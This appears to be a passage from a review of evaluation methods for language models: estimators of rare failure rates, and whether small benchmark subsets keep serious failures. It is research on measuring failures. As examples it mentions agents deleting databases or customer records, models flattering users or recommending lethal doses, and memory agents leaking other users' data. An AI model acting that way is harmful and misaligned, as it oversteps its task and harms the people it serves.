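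The result doesn't estimate how often Claude writes such replies in use, because the prompts are artificial. RareTrap turns random numbers into strings of 40 tokens from the vocabulary of a small "surrogate" model. The provider's safety filter blocked 73% of these prompts for Sonnet, which suggests that they bear little resemblance to ordinary questions. The rate also depends heavily on the choice of surrogate. Nemotron-Nano-9B reached 20,000 tokens 54.5% of the time with prompts from its own vocabulary, but only 0.9% of the time with prompts from the vocabulary of Qwen3-0.6B.

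Eshra and colleagues therefore call their probabilities "controlled reference measures" and warn against reading them as deployment rates. The measures can still help compare models that receive the same prompts. Under the Qwen3-0.6B surrogate, the rate of overlong replies among ten open-weight models ranged from 0.13% for Nemotron-3.5-Lightning to 100% for Phi-4-reasoning. Nemotron-3.5-Lightning had a lower rate than Qwen3.8-27B under both this surrogate and a second one, although both models' rates changed. RareTrap also gives the developer a set of prompts that trigger the failure, which can be used in later tests.

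Splitting works only if mild cases lead towards severe ones. Reply length is a natural scale. A hospital could try using the size of an overdose, but this may not work, because a misplaced decimal point takes a dose straight from correct to ten times too high, and prompts that produce slightly excessive doses may be no closer to that mistake than any others. Many failures have no scale at all, such as an agent deleting a database.

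Splitting can also apply to the replies to a single prompt. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model, but periodically shift sampling toward partial replies that seem more likely to end in failure. They use the model's internal representations to choose these replies, so they don't need to train a second model. If the method makes four copies of a partial reply, each copy carries a quarter of the original's weight, so the total weight stays the same.

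*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) describes a related method that favours replies with unusual values of some score, such as readability, when sampling, then corrects for the resulting bias. Yang and colleagues tested this method on their token events, using slightly more computing power than they used for their own method. It estimated moderately rare events accurately but found no instances of events with probabilities below about 1 in 100,000. This comparison comes from the developers of a competing method, and the events suited that method well.

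### Choosing between estimators

A developer that underestimates the rate of a rare, lethal error may release a dangerous model, while one that overestimates it may spend time on a problem that hardly exists. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that the best estimator depends on how heavily the evaluator penalizes underestimates and overestimates.

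Parulekar and Liu tested four estimators on Wu and Hilton's tiny models, using 256 target tokens with true rates between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. Two were Wu and Hilton's searches for triggering inputs, which use importance sampling. Wu and Hilton's third method divides the model's internal activations for each input into two parts and recombines them, so that 1,000 inputs give a million combinations. This assumes that the two parts vary independently. The fourth, Parulekar and Liu's own, applies splitting to the activations.

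The searches often found no triggering input for the rarest tokens and returned an estimate of exactly zero. A penalty based on the logarithm of the estimate is infinite at zero. Wu and Hilton had avoided this by rescaling every method's estimates to fit known answers, which a real evaluation doesn't have. Parulekar and Liu instead designed a penalty that stays finite at zero, with a setting for how much more it penalizes underestimates than overestimates.

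When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, their splitting method came first on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with the recombination method on the two-layer one. When underestimates were penalized more, the recombination method did best, because its estimates are usually too high. The penalty that Wu and Hilton used, for instance, is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. A hospital worried about lethal doses might reasonably prefer the recombination method, as long as it knows the estimates tend to be high.

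Neither method is precise for a single token. The spread of errors across tokens ranged from 0.6 to 3.1 orders of magnitude, depending on the method and model, so an individual estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of four and sometimes by a factor of 1,000.

The reference values are noisy too. An event with a rate of 1 in a billion appears about four times in 4.3 billion inputs, which gives a standard error of about 48%. That error is small compared with the estimators' errors, but it affects comparisons that give the rarest events the most weight. When Parulekar and Liu removed the noisiest reference values, they found that their method's advantage was concentrated among the rarer events.

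### Checks against real use

Each study had to find some way of knowing the true answer, and none used the behaviour of a deployed model:

| Study | What varies by chance | What the researchers compared estimates with |
|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues | Prompts and replies | Other prompts from the same generator, up to 1,000 times as many |
| Angell and colleagues | Replies to one prompt | 10,000 direct runs of each prompt |
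| Yang and colleagues | Replies to one prompt | Rates calculated mainly from token probabilities |
| Eshra and colleagues | Prompts | Direct sampling of the same artificial prompts |
| Parulekar and Liu | Inputs of random tokens | Counts from 4.3 billion random inputs |

These checks can show that a method's arithmetic works for the distribution it sampled from. Forecasting a rate in use also requires prompts like those that users send. OpenAI's Deployment Simulation provides such prompts, and OpenAI has compared the simulation's forecasts with real traffic. But the simulation counts failures directly, so it can't estimate rates much below 1 in 200,000.

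An evaluator could combine the methods by drawing prompts from recent conversations, estimating each one's elicitation probability by importance sampling, and extending Jones and colleagues' line to the volume of traffic expected after release. Angell and colleagues present their work as filling that gap in the forecasting method, and name a test on ordinary prompts as a valuable next step.

A large developer could check the estimated rate, though it would be difficult. In a billion messages a day, a failure with a rate of 1 in 10 million should occur about 100 times, but the grader's false alarms would far outnumber the real cases. Jones and colleagues suggest a more practical method, tracking the highest elicitation probability as prompts arrive and refitting the line after release. A developer could then compare each forecast with the worst prompt in the following month's traffic.

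## Can a small subset replace the full benchmark without losing the serious failures?

Estimating how often a rare failure occurs takes extra runs, but most evaluators are looking for ways to do fewer. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) reports that the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of AI agents, spent about $40,000 on nine benchmarks while running each agent only once. A single run of GAIA's 165 tasks cost as much as $2,829. Developers also repeat the same tests many times while training a model.

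A *micro-benchmark* is a small subset of a benchmark that stands in for the whole. Ling, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Testing Too Much?*, surveyed 119 papers on ways to shrink benchmarks and wrote down the goal they have in common:

difference between subset result and full result ≤ ε, at a lower cost than the full test,

where ε is the largest error the evaluator will accept. The "result" is usually an overall score or a ranking of models. *Rethinking LLM Evaluation* (2025) defines the task as finding the k items that best reconstruct the full score. A subset can meet either goal without containing a single item that exposes a lethal dose.

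### How evaluators choose the items

The simplest method is to draw items at random. If the hospital drew 100 of its 1,000 questions, model A's score would usually fall within about 5.5 points of its 90.5% on the full test. Stratified sampling draws a set number from each slice, for example 90 routine questions and 10 about doses, so no slice is left out by chance.

Other methods use the results of models that have already taken the full test. If models that pass one of a group of 40 questions tend to pass the rest, a new model's result on one of them gives a fair idea of how it would do on the others. A method called Anchor Points measures how closely earlier models' confidence on one question tracks their confidence on another, groups the questions where confidence rises and falls together, and keeps the most central question in each group.

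Item response theory gives a more detailed description of each item. In the version that Hofmann and colleagues use, the probability that a model passes an item is

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

Here θ is the model's *ability* and b is the item's *difficulty*, on the same scale. When they are equal, the model has a 50% chance. The item's *discrimination*, a, is how sharply the chance of passing rises with ability. How much an item helps to pin down a model's ability is its Fisher information, a² × P × (1 − P). These are three invented items:

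| Item | a | b | Weak model passes (θ = −1) | Strong model passes (θ = 1) | Information at θ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 2 | 0 | 12% | 88% | 1.00 |
| Blunt | 0.2 | 0 | 45% | 55% | 0.01 |
| Very easy | 2 | −3 | 98% | 99.97% | 0.01 |

For an AI model of middling ability, the sharp item is worth about 100 of either of the others. tinyBenchmarks fits a model of this kind to past results, clusters the items by their fitted values, and keeps the item nearest the centre of each cluster. It aims to predict each AI model's full score.

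Hofmann and colleagues developed Fluid Benchmarking, which chooses items while the test is running. After each answer, it updates its estimate of the model's ability and picks the most informative unused item for that level, so questions get harder after right answers and easier after wrong ones. Hofmann and colleagues fitted the item values to the results of 102 models, then tested the method on saved versions of six other models from different stages of training. They checked how well a ranking of these versions on one benchmark predicted their ranking on another benchmark of the same ability. With 10 items, the average error was 20.0 places for the plain score on random items, 14.1 for an ability estimate from random items, and 10.1 for Fluid Benchmarking. With 500 items, the errors were 9.1, 8.4 and 8.3, so choosing items adaptively mattered mainly for very short tests.

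Ling and colleagues point out that adaptive tests take longer because they ask questions one after another instead of all at once, and that models which answer different questions are harder to compare. The fitted values also go out of date. Any item that none of the 102 models could solve gets the maximum difficulty, so a new model that beats them all soon reaches a group of questions that the method can't tell apart.

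A new or private test has no past results to learn from. Yao, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Coresets Before Score Sets*, select items for this situation from their text alone. (A coreset is a small set that represents a larger one.) They convert each prompt and its answer into an embedding and look for the subset A that maximizes

f(A) = Σ over all items i of the similarity between i and the closest item in A.

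The method adds one prompt at a time, always the one that raises f the most. Yao and colleagues tried it on 61,498 prompts from 35 benchmarks, with 18 models including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. With 80 prompts, about two per benchmark, the average error in a model's overall score was 5.0% of the score, compared with 8.4% for random prompts.

Kjorvezir, Djukanović and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent and Distinctive*, also use only the text. They connect some pairs of prompts in a graph, then keep the largest set of prompts with no connections among them. Across four benchmarks and 66 models, subsets that left out 37% to 45% of the prompts ranked the models almost exactly as the full benchmarks did, with an average correlation of 0.992. Leaving out about 90% lowered the correlation to 0.905. The paper is unclear about what the subsets contain. Its stated aim is to remove near-duplicates,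 but its written rule connects prompts that are far apart, which would leave prompts that all resemble each other.

Ndzomga's rule for agent benchmarks, which keeps only the tasks that 30% to 70% of past agents passed, is the easiest to apply. In item response theory, a task is most informative when an agent's probability of passing it, P, is 50%, because P × (1 − P) is largest there. The rule removed 44% to 70% of the tasks from seven benchmarks. In several tests on agents whose results had not been used to choose the tasks, its rankings had an average correlation of 0.91 with the full rankings, compared with 0.82 for random subsets of the same size. It was much less accurate for the scores themselves, explaining about 67% of the variation between agents.

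The rule fails when too few tasks are of middling difficulty. On SciCode, a science programming benchmark, only four of 65 tasks qualified. The rule also requires running at least five to ten agents on the full benchmark first. *Evaluating More with Less* (2026) turns the rule into an ordering that starts with the tasks closest to 50%, but notes that the ordering still requires other agents' results on the same benchmark.

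### How small a subset can rank two models

Researchers usually judge a subset by its average error or by how well its ranking of many models matches the full ranking. Neither figure tells a buyer whether the subset will pick the better of two particular models. Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025), in *How Reliable Is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, measured this directly. They used the published results of 366 models on MMLU and 470 models on MMLU-Pro, BIG-Bench Hard and GPQA, and built subsets of 10 to 1,000 items with six methods, including Anchor Points, tinyBenchmarks and random sampling. For each subset, they

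1. grouped pairs of models by the gap between their scores on the full benchmark,
2. found the share of pairs in each group that the subset put in the right order,
3. reported the smallest gap at which this share reached 80%.

The paper calls the last figure the *minimum detectable ability difference*. If it is 5 points, the subset can reliably rank two models only when they are at least 5 points apart on the full benchmark.

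With 10 items, no method could reliably separate models less than 3 points apart on MMLU, 3.5 on MMLU-Pro, 6 on BIG-Bench Hard and 6.5 on GPQA. Most methods did much worse. On MMLU, the smallest gap that tinyBenchmarks could reliably detect was 12.5 points, and for random sampling it was 20. More items helped every method. On BIG-Bench Hard, the smallest detectable gap for tinyBenchmarks fell from 16 points with 10 items to 4 with 100 and 1 with 1,000.

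Anchor Points was the best method for very small subsets and the worst for the largest. When it selected 1,000 items from MMLU-Pro, 47% of its groups contained a single question, while the largest 10% contained half of all the questions. A few selected items therefore had to represent a very large number of others.

At about 250 items, random sampling became competitive with the other methods, and all of them could detect gaps of 2 points or less. On GPQA, which has only 448 questions, this took 200 items. An evaluator who can run 250 items therefore gains little from a more complex selection method, which also requires past results from many models.

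Buyers often compare models with similar scores. Yauney and colleagues looked at 32 small models, each with 8 billion parameters, on MMLU-Pro. With 25 items, every method needed a gap of at least 5 points to meet the 80% standard, and 51% of the pairs were no more than 5 points apart. A subset can miss that standard and still pick the better model more often than not, so the subsets didn't necessarily get half the comparisons wrong. But the standard is lenient, since it allows one wrong comparison in five. With 1,000 items, 21% of the pairs were still too close for most methods to rank reliably.

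These results also explain why a small subset can seem to work well. The best model is usually far ahead of most others, so even 25 items will generally put it near the top. Models in the middle of the ranking have more similar scores, so the subset is more likely to put them in the wrong order.

Averages also hide how much random subsets vary, and an evaluator who draws only one can't tell whether it is a good one. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026) explains mathematically why random subsets usually come close to the full score but occasionally miss by a lot, and proposes a method called BestRand that makes the large misses less common. In Ndzomga's results for CoreBench Hard, a benchmark about reproducing scientific results, random subsets of about 14 of the 45 tasks had an average correlation of 0.78 with the full ranking, but individual subsets ranged from 0.59 to 0.91.

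### Errors that cancel out

A subset can match the full benchmark's overall score and still misstate the scores for each type of question. Suppose the hospital draws 200 of its questions, 20 about doses and 180 routine, and model A passes 12 of the dose questions and 169 of the routine ones. Its overall score is 181 out of 200, or 90.5%, exactly as on the full test. The overall scores match only because the subset overstates model A's dose score (60% instead of 50%) and understates its routine score (93.9% instead of 95%).

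Yao and colleagues warn about this problem and measure it. Their benchmarks cover five abilities: using tools, coding, following instructions, knowledge and mathematics. The overall error lets mistakes on different abilities offset each other, whereas the error by ability takes the size of each mistake first and then averages. These are the results for subsets of 200 prompts, as a percentage of the true score:

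| Method | Overall error | Average error by ability |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 7.9% | 17.4% |
| Yao and colleagues' method | 5.3% | 11.3% |
| DPP-Dot-MI, a rival method that favours variety | 4.8% | 20.2% |

Someone who looked only at the overall error would choose DPP-Dot-MI, although its estimates of the separate abilities were worse than those from random prompts. The 20.2% has a margin of error of about 7 points either way, so the order of the last column isn't certain. Even the best method was off by 11% of the score for a typical ability. An ability that covers several whole benchmarks is also a very large slice. A subset of 200 prompts from 35 benchmarks is almost useless for a slice as small as children's doses.

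### What happens to rare failures

Suppose that five of the 1,000 items in a benchmark expose a serious failure, such as recommending a lethal dose. Each item has an 80% chance of being left out of a random 20% subset, so the chance of losing all five is about 0.8⁵, or 33%. In another 41% of subsets, exactly one remains. With a 10% subset, the chance of losing all five rises to 59%. To have a 95% chance of keeping at least one, the evaluator would need about 45% of the benchmark, more than twice the size of the 20% subset.

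The usual measures of a subset's quality would not show any of this. A model that fails all five items loses half a point on the full test, so leaving them out changes its score by at most about half a point, well within the error usually accepted for a subset.

Selecting items for how well they rank models can make things worse, because items that nearly all models pass add little to the ranking. If 99% of past models pass an item, P × (1 − P) is 0.0099, about one twenty-fifth of its value at 50%. The 30–70% rule excludes the item altogether. Suppose the danger in an agent task is that the agent deletes a customer's records, and 95% of past agents finish the task without doing so. The rule drops the task because it does little to show which agents are better overall. It also drops any task that every past agent got wrong, and with it any failure that all of them share.

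Filtering by discrimination can similarly remove questions that reveal serious failures. Hofmann and colleagues found that 100 random MMLU questions contained 0.75 mislabelled ones on average, while 100 questions chosen by Fluid Benchmarking contained 0.01. A wrong answer key gives strong models no advantage, so the question has low discrimination and the method avoids it. But if strong and weak models are equally likely to flatter a user or recommend a lethal dose, the questions that reveal these failures also have low discrimination, so the method would avoid them too, even though they are valid.

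Methods that use only the text don't take model performance into account, so they aren't designed to exclude such items. But they favour prompts that resemble many others, and an unusual prompt adds little to the total similarity that Yao and colleagues maximize.

A small set of items can be very good at revealing failures if it is chosen for that purpose. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) studies models that score almost perfectly on existing benchmarks and finds that a small share of possible inputs causes most of their failures. It uses this pattern to estimate very low failure rates with fewer runs, and finds substantially different failure rates among models with indistinguishable benchmark scores. This method again oversamples risky slices, so the resulting items would be a poor sample for estimating an ordinary score.

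### MemRiskBench, a subset designed to keep risks

One study tries to preserve the ranking and the risks together. Jiang, Yuan and Li (2026), in *MemRiskBench*, test agents that remember information from one session to the next. The benchmark has 120 scripted episodes, 24 for each of five risks:

- relying on an outdated memory,
- choosing wrongly between two conflicting memories,
- revealing one user's information to another,
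- using a memory that the user has asked it to delete,
- forgetting a restriction, such as "do not send".

A program checks each episode against fixed rules, so no language model has to judge the outcome. Jiang and colleagues ran five small open-weight models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. They then selected 24 episodes, or 20%, with a method that adds one episode at a time to maximize

rank correlation with the full benchmark + share of risk types covered + share of high-risk models detected.

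They call a model "high-risk" if its pass rate is among the lowest two of the five. The main results for subsets of 24 episodes are:

| Method | Rank correlation | Risk types covered | High-risk models detected | Failures covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.733 | 0.942 | 0.600 | 0.201 |
| Stratified by risk type | 0.698 | 1.000 | 0.345 | 0.178 |
| Episodes on which models disagree most | 0.975 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.289 |
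| Clustering on all features | 0.962 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.289 |
| Clustering on features of the agents' records | 0.975 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.316 |
| Jiang and colleagues' selector | 0.975 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.316 |

Stratified sampling covered every type of risk but found only about a third of the high-risk models. Jiang and colleagues take this as evidence that an evaluator needs a purpose-built selector. The result is a useful warning that a subset can include every risk type and still misrepresent the models. But the gap between stratified and random sampling is hard to explain, because a random subset would also have about five episodes of each type and so should be very similar to a stratified one.

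The table gives little reason to prefer the new selector to simpler methods. Clustering on the agents' records matches it on all four measures, and choosing the episodes on which models disagree matches it on three and comes close on the fourth. The paper's text contradicts the table by saying that clustering on the records lost half the high-risk models. This may be a mix-up with the other clustering method. Jiang and colleagues also removed the selector's inputs one at a time. Only removing the spread of pass rates between models affected the ranking, and that spread is nearly the same thing as disagreement.

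The selector also scores high partly because its formula adds up three of the four measures in the table, calculated on the same models.

A better test uses a model that wasn't used to select the subset. Jiang and colleagues left out the smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and selected 24 episodes using the other four. Twenty of these were about conflicting memories, and since the subset covered all five risks, each of the other four risks can have had only one episode. On the full benchmark, Qwen2.5-1.5B did worst at keeping other users' information private, passing 1 of 24 episodes, and the subset would have tested this only once. The model's pass rate was 81.2% on the subset, compared with 77.5% reported for the full benchmark. Jiang and colleagues describe this experiment as a check of the concept and don't claim that it generalizes.

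"High-risk" is also a misleading name for a model with a low overall score. Qwen2.5-1.5B had the lowest pass rate but obeyed all 24 restrictions. Phi-3.5-mini had the highest pass rate (89 of 120 episodes, according to the per-risk results) but broke three restrictions, more than any other model. With so few episodes, this difference could be due to chance. Still, for a user who cares most about restrictions, the "high-risk" label could go to the wrong model.

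The last column comes closest to measuring whether a subset keeps the serious failures, and even the best subsets score only 0.316. That score would be consistent with a subset containing 24 of the 76 episodes that at least one model failed. If so, no subset of 24 episodes could score higher, and more than two-thirds of the episodes that revealed a failure had to be left out. The column also does not distinguish a harmless mistake, such as using an old address, from a serious breach of privacy.

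The abstract illustrates how averages can hide a risk with a model that has 78% average accuracy but "may still leak data in 4% of episodes". In the results, however, 4% is the share of leakage episodes that Qwen2.5-1.5B passed, so it failed 96%. The true leak rate is probably lower than 96%, because the standard scoring also counts refusals as failures, although refusing is the safe response in these episodes. The overall figures are uncertain too, because the results for each risk combine to give pass rates of 59% to 74%, while the text reports task success rates of 77.5% to 88.5%. The two may measure different things.

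The most important limit is that the risks in MemRiskBench are common. Each type makes up a fifth of the episodes, so a random subset will nearly always contain some of each, and the models failed about a third of their attempts. To test whether a selector keeps rare, serious failures, researchers would need a benchmark in which perhaps one item in 200 exposes such a failure, and they would have to use models that were not used to develop the selector.

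### What a subset is good for

Small subsets are useful when a mistaken conclusion would do little harm and the differences in performance are large. A developer can use one to follow a model's progress during training or to discard candidates that are clearly worse. Yauney and colleagues consider even 10 well-chosen items enough for a general sense of a model's performance on benchmarks such as MMLU-Pro.

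A subset can also keep a leaderboard up to date if someone checks it from time to time. Ndzomga recommends publishing the ranking on the reduced set but not the raw score, which isn't comparable with a full score. Some agents should still run the full benchmark, and its operators should choose new tasks if the correlation between the two rankings falls below 0.75. A full run is also needed after a large jump in ability, which can quickly make the old tasks too easy.

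To distinguish two models with similar scores, an evaluator needs several hundred items or more, and sometimes even the full benchmark isn't enough. Ling and colleagues advise leaving a comparison unresolved when the chosen items can't separate the models. They found no fixed fraction of a benchmark that is safe to use in every case, and they note that researchers still need complete results for formal reports and for comparison with earlier work.

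A subset chosen to reproduce a score or a ranking is unsuitable for deciding whether a model is safe to release. When the evaluator already knows which items are dangerous, there is a cheap remedy. The hospital could keep all 100 dose questions and draw 100 of the 900 routine ones, then weight the two slices as in the full test. These are the 95% intervals around model A's full-test scores:

| 200 questions | Overall score | Dose score |
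|---|---|---|
| Random | ±3.6 points | about ±20 points |
| All dose questions, random routine questions | ±3.6 points | exact |

The second subset costs the same and estimates the overall score just as precisely. It also reveals every dose error the full test would have found. The hospital can choose this subset only because it knows that doses matter. If A has a weakness that nobody has noticed yet, the 800 questions left out may contain the only evidence of it.
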